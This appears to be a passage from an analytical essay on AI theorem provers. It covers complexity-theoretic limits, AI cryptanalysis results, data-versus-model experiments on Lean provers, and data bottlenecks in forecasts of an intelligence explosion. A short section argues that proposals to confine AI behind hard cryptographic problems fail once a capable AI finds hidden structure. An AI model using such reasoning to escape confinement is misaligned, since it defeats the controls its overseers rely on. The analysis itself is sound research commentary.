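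The search also does not need to be reliable. Gwern notes that randomised algorithms are often faster if occasional errors are acceptable, and a prover can make far more errors than that. It can be wrong 999 times in 1,000, because the checker discards the failures.

Complexity classes ignore constant factors such as a computer's speed, so two agents facing the same hard problem can still perform very differently. For mathematics, this is the weakest of Gwern's replies, because speed helps little in a blind search for proofs. If there are 30 plausible tactics at each step, a computer that is a million times faster can search only about four steps deeper, since 30⁴ is 810,000.

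Small advantages compound over many games or steps. Gwern calculates that a chess program expected to score 94% against the world's best player in single games would win 99.8% of five-game matches. The effect is similar in a long proof, because every step has to work. A prover that chooses a workable tactic 90% of the time completes a 50-step proof in about 0.5% of attempts, while one that does so 95% of the time succeeds in 7.7%, about 15 times as often. A theorem proved once can also shorten many later proofs.

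Gwern also quotes Aaronson's observation that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers. The difficulty of finding proofs is therefore not enough reason by itself to expect machines to stop at the level of human mathematicians.

### What training data can change

Training cannot get around a worst-case bound, because the trained network is itself an algorithm. Fortnow points out that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that every possible set of network weights fails on problems like finding a large group of mutual friends. A family of networks, with a new and larger one trained for each problem size, can in principle do things that no single algorithm can. But complexity theorists have strong reasons to think that even such a family would not be enough for NP-complete problems.

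Training can change the order in which a prover makes its guesses. If the model gives a correct proof probability q, it will need about 1/q attempts to find it. Suppose a theorem has a single 20-step proof, and there are 30 plausible tactics at each step:

| Probability the model gives the right tactic at each step | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 30 (no training) | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 50% | About 1 million |
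| 80% | 87 |

The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but if the prover guesses each step correctly 80% of the time, it grows by only a quarter with each step. Better guesses reduce the base of the exponential, which a faster computer can't do, so Gwern's reply about constant factors understates what a good prover can gain.

These savings depend on the new problem having something in common with the old ones. No training set could help with every possible statement, but the problems people pose come from a few subjects and share many methods. The provers score lower on Tao's unfamiliar definitions, which shows that even a change in the wording of the mathematics reduces the benefit. How far the benefit extends has to be measured, because it can't be derived from complexity theory.

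### A problem that gives no clues

Self-play works best when intermediate problems lead up to a theorem one idea at a time. Mathematics has many such problems, including lemmas, special cases and weaker versions of the theorem, but some cryptographic functions seem to have none.

SHA-256 is a widely used function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Computing it takes a tiny fraction of a second, but no one knows a practical way to recover an input from the output. Changing one bit of the input changes about half the output bits, so a guess that is almost right looks no better than any other.

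Recovering a function's input from its output is a formal problem, and anyone can check a guess reliably by computing the function. Training data are also unlimited. A program can choose a random input, compute the output, and store the output as the question and the input as the answer, as Lample and Charton did with integrals.

But if the function is secure, none of these data will help. The standard definition says that a function f is one-way if it is easy to compute and, for every efficient algorithm A,

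$$\Pr_x\big[f(A(f(x)))=f(x)\big]\ \text{ is negligible,}$$

where x is a random input. The definition covers algorithms that first generate millions of examples, train a network on them, and then use the network to guess. Any training loop that runs in a feasible time is just another A.

Easier versions of the problem don't help either. If all but 20 bits of the input are revealed, a program can find the rest in about a million tries, and with 21 bits missing it needs about two million. With all 256 missing, there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. A solver can work up through these versions, but as far as anyone knows, solving one teaches it nothing useful about the next. More data or a more capable model would therefore bring almost no progress, and each doubling of computing power would let the solver find only one more missing bit.

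Such problems also exist within mathematics. If someone computes the SHA-256 output of a random 256-bit input and then discards the input, "Some 256-bit input produces this output" is a true theorem. It has a fairly short proof, which gives the input and works through the calculation, but no known prover could find it. If SHA-256 is as secure as cryptographers believe, a closed loop can therefore never prove every theorem that has a short proof. Mathematicians have little reason to care about such theorems, though.

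No one has proved that SHA-256 or any other function is one-way, and a function that seems to give no clues may give some that no one has found. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, groups cryptographic systems by how much mathematical structure they have. SHA-256 and the encryption standard AES have little, while RSA, elliptic-curve systems and the newer lattice-based systems have a lot, which attackers might be able to exploit after a mathematical discovery.

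AI has already made one such discovery. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview analysed HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Working largely alone for about 60 hours, the model found a hidden symmetry that roughly halved the scheme's effective key strength. For the smallest test version, the work needed to recover a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a 67-million-fold reduction. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US government's process for choosing standards.

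Anthropic later published a method for attacking the new lattice-based standards with a quantum computer. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the method poses no immediate danger and that three companion papers support the security of lattice-based systems. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that further unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the US National Security Agency to advise an immediate move to quantum-resistant encryption.

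These cases weaken Adams's proposal to confine AI with hard problems. A barrier built from a problem with hidden structure holds only until someone finds that structure, and a more capable AI is more likely to find it.

### Hardness that AI has removed and established

Researchers can rarely prove that a problem is hard, so they often assume that a few well-studied problems are hard and deduce from this that others are too. In 2026, AI disproved several of these assumptions and proved others.

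The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent. A similar hypothesis was that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. An internal Anthropic model refuted both, and in October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a simplified and strengthened version of the proof. The exponents fell to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

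The practical gain is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, and a more complicated algorithm could easily cancel that saving by doing more work at each step. Both problems were already in P, so the result has no direct bearing on NP-hard problems.

Another refutation did concern an NP-complete problem. Under the exponential time hypothesis, solving SAT formulas with n variables and three terms per clause takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that, though still faster than any polynomial. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than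 any computer could store. Disproving a theoretical limit therefore doesn't necessarily make any real problem easier to solve.

AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, as a result, for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to guarantee even a slightly better approximation than the standard technique provides. One example is Max-Cut, which asks how to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard technique always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. Gwern's reply about approximate answers therefore has limits too, although these again concern the worst case.

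Finding proofs is NP-hard in general, but such limits do little to constrain a prover. For example, AI found a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof relies on a completely new and bizarre construction.

### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

AI has not settled whether P = NP, and experts disagree about whether it soon will. In November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". A week later, Fortnow responded to the general excitement with a long-held prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine".

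Aaronson's confidence comes from a series of lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm of a certain kind can do better than some limit. OpenAI had just proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^(9/4) steps and no fewer. Aaronson had never expected proving that the exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with all the minus signs changed to plus. One can compute the determinant with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. As Fortnow describes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's paper shows that the permanent of an n × n matrix requires at least

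$$2^{\,c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

of them for some constant c > 0, which eventually exceeds any polynomial.

Fortnow's doubts come from how much a proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out. An algorithm doesn't have to search for a solution or make sense to people. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) gives a deliberately silly example that tries to detect groups of mutual friends by calculating a list of numbers from the whole network and comparing those in prime positions. This algorithm doesn't work, but a proof would have to rule it out, along with infinitely many others. Researchers have also proved that some standard techniques, such as simulating other algorithms step by step, cannot settle the question.

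Fortnow's record on AI and mathematics is mixed. In June, the same post described a "huge chasm" between the combinatorial problems that AI had solved and the Millennium problems, and by November AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Fortnow has also admitted failing to foresee in 2022 that AI would be finding proofs within five years. But VP ≠ VNP does not answer the main objection, because it rules out only methods built from additions and multiplications. Aaronson's prediction fits the recent trend better, but Fortnow has identified a specific obstacle that no published result has overcome.

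Whether P equals NP makes little difference for provers. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers and neural networks work well on every problem people care about.

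## Experiments that separate the effect of data from the effect of models

A clean test would be to train a small and a large network, each once on a small set of proofs and once on a large one, and compare the four resulting provers. Both sets would be fixed in advance.

Separating the effects of data and models is harder when compute must be kept equal. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, so the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model for four passes through a corpus is enough for only one pass with a 32-billion-parameter model. An experimenter can match the two models on passes or on compute, but not on both. Testing raises the same problem, since one attempt by the larger model takes about as much compute as four by the smaller.

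The published experiments on Lean provers fill in parts of this grid.

### Provers of different sizes

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained two provers, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. They first had a general model, DeepSeek-V3, split hard theorems into smaller steps, and an earlier 7-billion-parameter prover proved each step. They used the assembled proofs, a few hundred in all, to prepare the large prover for reinforcement learning. They then trained the small prover on the large one's output and put it through the same kind of reinforcement learning.

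The two provers learned from much the same proofs, so comparing them is close to a test of size alone, although they started from different pretrained models. With 32 attempts per problem, the large prover solved 82.4% of the miniF2F test and the small one 75.6%, so 96 times as many parameters added about 7 points. With 8,192 attempts, the small prover reached 82.0%.

A few months later, a much smaller prover beat the large one. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, started from the general models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and trained them in stages:

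1. Both DeepSeek provers wrote proofs, and the Qwen models learned from the ones that Lean accepted.
2. The models learned to repair failed proofs using Lean's error messages, partly from repairs by the 671-billion-parameter prover.
3. The models trained on new problems pitched near their own level, which Lin and colleagues call scaffolded data.
4. Reinforcement learning followed, on problems that the models solved sometimes but in no more than three-quarters of their attempts.

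The scaffolded problems came from two sources. The first was failed proofs, from which a Lean command extracted each unproved step as a new problem, much as in Pythagoras-Prover. The negation of each step was also included, because the step might be false. The second source was a language model, which wrote easier versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones.

| Prover | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
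|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.6% | – | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4% | – | 88.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with self-correction | 86.7% | 89.3% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B with self-correction | 90.4% | 92.6% | – |

On miniF2F, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 671-billion-parameter one without self-correction and with the same number of attempts, so neither explains the result. But the lead at 32 attempts is 2.2 points, or about five problems out of 244. On PutnamBench, where scores were still low, self-correction and extra attempts account for most of the improvement:

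| Prover | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, 32 attempts | 22 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, 32 attempts | 43 |
| The same with self-correction | 57 |
| The same with self-correction, 184 attempts | 86 |

Only 21 of the 64 additional problems come from the new model and its training. With 1,024 attempts, the DeepSeek prover solved 47 problems, slightly more than Goedel-Prover-V2 solved with 32 attempts and no self-correction.

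The small prover's first proofs came from the large one, and the two had different starting models, so the comparison doesn't show that good data makes size unnecessary. Similar caution applies to Self-Guided Self-Play, whose small model outperformed the same large prover on problems the small model had trained on. Lin and colleagues tested the effects of reinforcement learning, of error messages and of averaging the trained model's parameters with the original's. But their main results include no version trained without the scaffolded problems, so we don't know how much those problems contributed.

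The two Goedel models are more useful for measuring the effect of size, since they went through the same training stages. Quadrupling the parameters added 3.5 points at 32 attempts and 2.0 at 8,192. The small model needed 1,024 attempts to roughly match the large one's score at 32. If each attempt takes four times as much compute with the large model, the large model still reached that score with about one-eighth of the compute.

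This nearly completes the grid for miniF2F when combined with Nabi and colleagues' comparison of general and Lean-trained models of the same two sizes. Lean training added 33 to 38 points, about ten times as much as quadrupling the size of a trained model. However, this compares models with Lean training to models with almost none, and the next million proofs would surely add less than the first million. Size also mattered more on unfamiliar material, as the two Goedel models' scores on TaoBench showed.

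Lin and colleagues also found that errors in the data can be mistaken for weakness in the model. People checked a sample of the problems that no prover had solved in an earlier translated collection, and judged over 80% of the sample to be mistranslated. A larger model would have made little progress on the mistranslated problems.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, a closed loop will stop improving the model once it reliably solves every problem it used to solve occasionally. Further progress will then require a better pretrained model or data from outside the loop.

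Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found evidence for this view. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model's chance of solving problem i in one attempt is pᵢ, then for n problems its expected value is

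$$\text{pass@}k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the original models caught up and passed them as k grew. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The original models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

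An invented example with two problems shows how both trends can occur together:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Training made the model much better at A and worse at B. With one attempt, the comparison between the two versions depends mostly on A, but with 256 attempts both are certain to solve A, so it depends only on B.

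Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. Distillation raised pass@k at every k they tested. New data could therefore extend what the model was able to solve, which reinforcement learning on its own attempts had not done.

### How pass@k can mislead

Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. On one common benchmark, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. But guessing can't explain much of Yue and colleagues' result. They read solutions to the hardest problems that the original model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case. They also saw the same pattern in programming,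 where lucky guesses rarely pass the tests.

Easy benchmarks are a more serious problem. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) reports that many original models already solve nearly all of two standard test sets within 1,024 attempts, which leaves a trained model almost nothing new to solve. It collects problems that common models with up to 8 billion parameters fail even with that many attempts. Existing models trained by reinforcement learning did poorly on these problems, so the lack of room for improvement on the standard sets is only part of the explanation.

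A limit on answer length can have the opposite effect, making reinforcement learning look as if it taught something new. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with their originals on mathematics and physics problems, giving each model eight attempts per problem. It divided each gain into the parts that came from finishing more answers within the limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the original had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts.

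When answers were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Yang also selected problems on which the trained models did better under the 4,000-token limit, scoring 68% to the originals' 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the originals scored 80% on these problems. Solving new problems never added more than 2.1 points. But all 20 originals could already reason at length, and Yang notes that distillation had widened the range of problems they could solve, so they may have had less left to gain.

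Pass@k can also hide gains in reliability that make long proofs possible. Suppose training raises the chance of proving a certain kind of lemma from 1 in 200 to 9 in 10. At k = 1,024, pass@k barely changes, because the model could already almost always prove such a lemma within 1,024 attempts. But if a theorem needs ten such lemmas proved in a single attempt, the chance of success rises from about 1 in 10²³ to 35%. A checker that accepts lemmas one at a time reduces this effect, because the prover can retry each lemma separately.

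### The same dispute in Lean

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) repeated the test in Lean, where a guessed answer gets no reward without a proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on 9,600 theorems with a standard reinforcement learning method. The trained prover did better than the original when given up to about 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when given more.

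They traced this to the learning rule, which mostly reinforced proofs the model was already likely to produce and rarely reinforced unusual ones. But the unusual proofs matter most when the model gets many attempts. If a model's chance of proving a theorem is 1 in 8, raising it by a fifth makes no visible difference over 512 attempts. If the chance is 1 in 512, the same increase lifts success over 512 attempts from 63% to 70%.

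He and colleagues therefore changed the reward. For a group of G attempts at the same theorem, ranked from 0 for the one the model finds most likely, a correct proof earns

$$r_i=1-0.25\,\frac{G-\text{rank}(y_i)}{G}.$$

With 32 attempts, a correct proof scores 0.75 if it is the most likely and 0.99 if it is the least likely. This improved results with many attempts but slightly worsened them with one or two.

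They also counted the theorems that each method solved in one pass through the training set, with 32 attempts per theorem. The untrained prover solved 7,707, standard training 7,860, and the best version of the new method 8,065. That version took two rounds of updates per batch instead of one, so it used more computing power. But the starting model and the theorems were the same, so the way the prover learned must have caused the improvement. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw therefore comes at least partly from the algorithm.

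Other changes to the learning rule have had small effects. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) gave partial credit for the valid steps of a failed proof. Adding this training to the STP self-play model raised its miniF2F score from 55.9% to 57.1% with 32 attempts per problem, and part of the gain may come from training for longer. The paper's tables also show a much larger difference between two provers with 7 billion parameters each. The first Goedel-Prover scored 56.9%, and the supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 scored 46.2%.

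### What the original model has to supply

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, came closest to a clean test of the effect of data. They trained 100-million-parameter networks from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew everything in the training data. Each problem was a chain of arithmetic operations told as a story, for instance about animals in a zoo.

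In one experiment, neural networks first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then made them more reliable on such problems without raising pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. But when the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the networks could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points on those and on longer problems. Training on problems far too hard for the networks brought no such gain.

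In another experiment, they varied the share of first-stage data that used a second kind of story, and included only the simplest problems of that kind. When the share was zero or 0.1%, later reinforcement learning failed to transfer the networks' skills to the second kind of story. When it was 1%, the skills transferred, even to problems with 20 operations.

The two sides may disagree because Yue and colleagues mostly tested kinds of problems that the original models already knew well, while studies that report new abilities often use unfamiliar tasks or train for longer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), for example, describes models that made little apparent progress on families of programming problems and then suddenly began to generalise. A shorter training run would have missed this improvement. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a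 consensus that reinforcement learning may unlock new behaviour when a task is just beyond what the model can do.

A few well-chosen examples can help a model solve problems that were previously too hard for it. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems before applying reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is a large effect for so little new data, but the 60 solutions may not account for all of it, because the method also chose the later training problems by difficulty.

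Earlier training data can determine whether reinforcement learning works at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same method greatly improved Alibaba's Qwen models but failed on Meta's Llama. The guide attributes the difference to the reasoning-heavy text in Qwen's training data rather than to the models' size or design. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites a similar case, in which a model that had stopped improving began to improve again after extra training on text with many examples of certain reasoning habits. It recommends choosing such text for the skills that reinforcement learning will later need, not just for its immediate effect on test scores.

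A model often has more ability before reinforcement learning than its scores suggest. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained version's choice wherever the two versions preferred different next tokens. Replacing these tokens, about 4% of the total, raised the original model's score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained version's 19.3%. Just making the original model start each solution with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained version 61.4%.

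When a prover has stopped improving, these experiments support adding examples of the skills it lacks, or changing the learning rule, before adding more problems of the same kind. None of them compared networks of different sizes trained on the same controlled data, so they don't show whether a larger network would have needed the extra examples.

### General-purpose models with Lean tools

In 2025, the best open provers were models with specialised training on Lean proofs. By 2026, general-purpose models were outscoring them when they could run Lean and search Mathlib. Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Architect*, list several such systems:

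| System | Main model | PutnamBench | 2025 Putnam competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Specialised prover | 13.0% | – |
| AxProverBase | Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.7% | – |
| Hilbert | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | – |
| Goedel-Architect | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.6% | – |
| Goedel-Architect with proofs in ordinary language | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.8% | 11 of 12 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 12 of 12 |

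The systems used very different amounts of computing power. Goedel-Architect's main run cost $294 for all 672 problems, compared with an estimated $163,000 for a single run of Hilbert. Hilbert also assigns the smallest subproblems to a second model that acts as a prover, so it is a less clear example of a general model working alone.

Goedel-Architect begins with a blueprint, which lists the definitions and lemmas leading up to the theorem. The model tries to prove or disprove each lemma in Lean, then uses the failures to revise the blueprint. For example, one lemma stated that every non-decreasing function f on the natural numbers with whole-number values and f(mn) = f(m)f(n) is a power function. The model found a counterexample, the function that is always 0, and added the condition f(1) = 1. It solved 200 PutnamBench problems with the first blueprints and a total of 508 after 16 rounds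 of revision.

Chung and colleagues also ran the same model in simpler ways, which separates its training from the way it works:

| How DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked | miniF2F | 200 PutnamBench problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote whole proofs without tools, 32 attempts | 67.6% | 6.5% |
| Used Lean and a Mathlib search, 32 attempts | 97.1% | 54.5% |
| Goedel-Architect, one run with repeated revision | 99.2% | 76.0% |

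The model's parameters and training data were the same in every row. Without tools, it did worse than Goedel-Prover-V2-8B on miniF2F and about as well as Goedel-Prover-V2-32B on PutnamBench, where the 32B model solved 43 of 644 problems. Letting it test its proofs and look up lemmas raised its PutnamBench score eightfold. Lean training and access to Lean therefore seem to partly substitute for each other, at least for a strong general model.

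The same approach works for software, where human-written proofs are even scarcer. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 access to Lean and a library search and asked it to write programs and prove them correct. With up to 50 model calls per task, it succeeded on 95% of 423 specifications. The shortage of verified code evidently did not limit the model on tasks of that difficulty.

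Goedel-Architect's failures also suggest that it lacked workable plans rather than Lean proofs. It failed to solve nine problems in 4 to 12 runs each, then solved all nine when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it a proof of each in ordinary language. Gemini, the stronger model, supplied the plans but wrote no Lean.

*Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading general models found the right answer to over 80% of a set of competition problems on which formal provers solved under 10%. This gap between mathematical and formal skill, like the one on MathAdv, exaggerates the difficulty of Lean itself.

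### Better models or unseen training data?

General-purpose models may also have been trained on Lean, so these results do not show that models matter more than data. DeepSeek-V4-Flash proved two-thirds of the miniF2F problems without tools, which would be impossible without Lean in its training data. DeepSeek had also built DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so it had many checked proofs that it could have used to train later models. The parameters of V4-Flash are public, but researchers cannot tell from them what data it was trained on. Anthropic and Google do not release even the parameters of Claude and Gemini.

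The number of parameters is also inconclusive, because a larger network does not necessarily do more computation per step. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for any one token.

On TaoBench, the three general models lost 13 to 23 percentage points when problems used Tao's definitions, somewhat less than the specialised provers lost on average. This is indirect evidence that general models depend a little less on familiar definitions, but they still benefit from having seen Mathlib or from being able to use its theorems.

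Scores on old competition problems can also be inflated if a model's training data included the solutions. Chung and colleagues tested Goedel-Architect on the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after all their models' training data ended. It solved three, each with the help of a proof by Gemini. Six hard problems are too few to show how much familiarity had helped on the older tests.

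A better experiment would train two copies of a model on a fully public training set, one on everything and the other on everything except Lean code. Both would then get the same Lean manual, tools and computing budget. If the second copy soon caught up, that would suggest general reasoning matters more than examples of Lean. Testing models on a newly invented proof language would serve the same purpose when their training data is secret, because none of them could have seen the language before.

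### Agents that write formal libraries

AI agents now produce formal mathematics on the scale of human-written libraries. In September 2026, dozens of Anthropic's agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its agents took 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Anthropic and its partner Theorem have also used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

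Closed company systems did much of this work, but *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a public system that does something similar on a smaller scale. It formalised seven theorems from two research papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems in the process. One kind of agent writes a plan, a second compares the Lean statements with the paper's, a third proves single lemmas, and a fourth repairs the plan. A commercial single-agent system failed on both papers after tens of hours.

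They argue that coherence is the main difficulty in such projects. A small change to a definition can break distant proofs, and an agent can spend hours proving a valid theorem that the paper doesn't need. Neither more training proofs nor a better prover for single lemmas would necessarily prevent these problems. But the approach assumes that Mathlib already contains the background theory, so gaps in the library remain a constraint.

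It is unclear whether these new libraries will improve later models, because no published experiment seems to have trained one model with such a library and another without it. Proofs by one model can help to train another, as DeepSeek's did for Goedel-Prover-V2. But those were proofs of many separate problems, while a formalisation of one theorem may contain thousands of lemmas about a few specialised objects. In the closest published result, NanoProof gained nothing from extra Lean code, which is weak evidence against a benefit.

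A new library could help in two ways. Any prover that can search it could use its definitions and lemmas, even without training on it, and models trained on its proofs could learn methods that also work elsewhere. To separate these effects, an experimenter would give all the models access to the library but train only some of them on it, training the others on an equal number of proofs on other subjects. The test theorems would have to come from outside the library. If the models trained on the library did no better than the others, it would still be useful as a reference.

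### Why the famous proofs of 2026 do not settle the question

AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture show that training data does not limit a model to theorems people have already proved, because neither had a human proof to learn from. But both subjects have a large human literature, and a model may have learned most of the methods it needed from that.

Explaining why the models succeeded requires knowing what changed since earlier models failed. A laboratory might have trained a larger network, added millions of checked proofs, improved its learning algorithm, or let more agents work for longer, and it may well have done all of these at once. The finished proof would look the same in each case, and the laboratories have not published enough about their models' training to tell the cases apart.

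The proofs are also selected successes, so estimating the effect of any input requires knowing how many other problems the same models attempted, how much computing power they used, and how an earlier model would have done with the same budget. Even rerunning last year's model with this year's agents and computing budget would help. If it found one of these proofs, then neither new training data nor a new network was necessary for that proof.

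## What a data shortage would do to forecasts of accelerating AI progress

AI companies are trying to automate their own research. If they succeed, better models would help build still better ones, and some forecasters expect this feedback to accelerate progress even without more chips. They call the result a software intelligence explosion. A shortage of data could slow or prevent it, because today's models need enormous numbers of examples to learn a skill.

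Forecasters who expect AI progress to accelerate are interested in formal domains because theorem provers have learned so much from their own proof attempts, which a computer can check. If models could learn AI research in the same way, they would need few new examples from people. The news site Transformer reports in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that optimists expect automating AI research to be relatively easy, because a computer can check code and AI companies already employ the experts.

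Whether progress accelerates also depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let S be the level of AI software and R the total research effort so far. Forecasters often use a number r, which says how many times S doubles when R doubles. If AI does the research, the effort per month is proportional to S, and the time T that each doubling of S takes follows a simple rule:

$$S\propto R^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}\propto S\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n}=2^{\frac1r-1}.$$

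If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.75, each takes 26% longer, so progress slows.

### Davidson's argument

In Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson looked for a data shortage severe enough to stop AI progress from accelerating and did not find one.

Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to be a problem. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate software progress, which means getting the same capabilities from less computing power and less data. Such progress does not require ever-larger training sets, and although it takes many experiments, researchers can use the same data in each.

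Data quality is more of a problem. Companies have mostly improved their data by drawing on what people already know. OpenAI's Project Mercury, for example, reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training AI. Once an AI model is better than the best specialists, they can't provide better examples, so the company has to produce its own. It might run a model on a problem for much longer than usual, then train the next model on the result. Davidson expects this to work, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, but to be slower than copying experts.

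Models may lack training data about new AI techniques. A model learns how today's networks work from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, not just from the paper that introduced the design. If AI invents a replacement, that body of writing won't exist for the new design, so the next model may be worse at research on it than on the old one. AI could write the missing material itself, but that would take computing power, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. Davidson calls this burden the "paradigm tax". It is large because language models currently train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

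Davidson concludes that the problems with quality and coverage would slow progress without stopping its acceleration. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a lack of data made every stage take 50% longer, the two stages would take six months and one and a half months, so the second would still be four times as fast as the first. Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the whole process take more than twice as long.

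### Is the handicap the same at every stage?

This conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. A handicap that grows can cancel the acceleration:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 4 months | 1 month |
| Both stages take 1.5 times as long | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| The second stage takes 6 times as long | 6 months | 6 months |

In Davidson's example, the handicap would have to quadruple between stages to do this, but the example assumes very strong acceleration. In the model above with r = 1.5, the handicap would have to grow by only 26% with each doubling of software.

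Davidson replies that once AI has passed the best human examples, neither the next step nor the one after it can use them, so their loss makes both steps harder and there is no reason for it to affect the second more. This shows that AI loses the human examples only once, but not that replacements are equally hard to construct at every level. Experiments on self-play give some reason to doubt that they are. Late in training, Pu and colleagues' conjecturer wrote hardly any usable problems, and Self-Guided Self-Play solved fewer and fewer new targets. But those experiments kept the network and the learning algorithm fixed, while an intelligence explosion would improve both.

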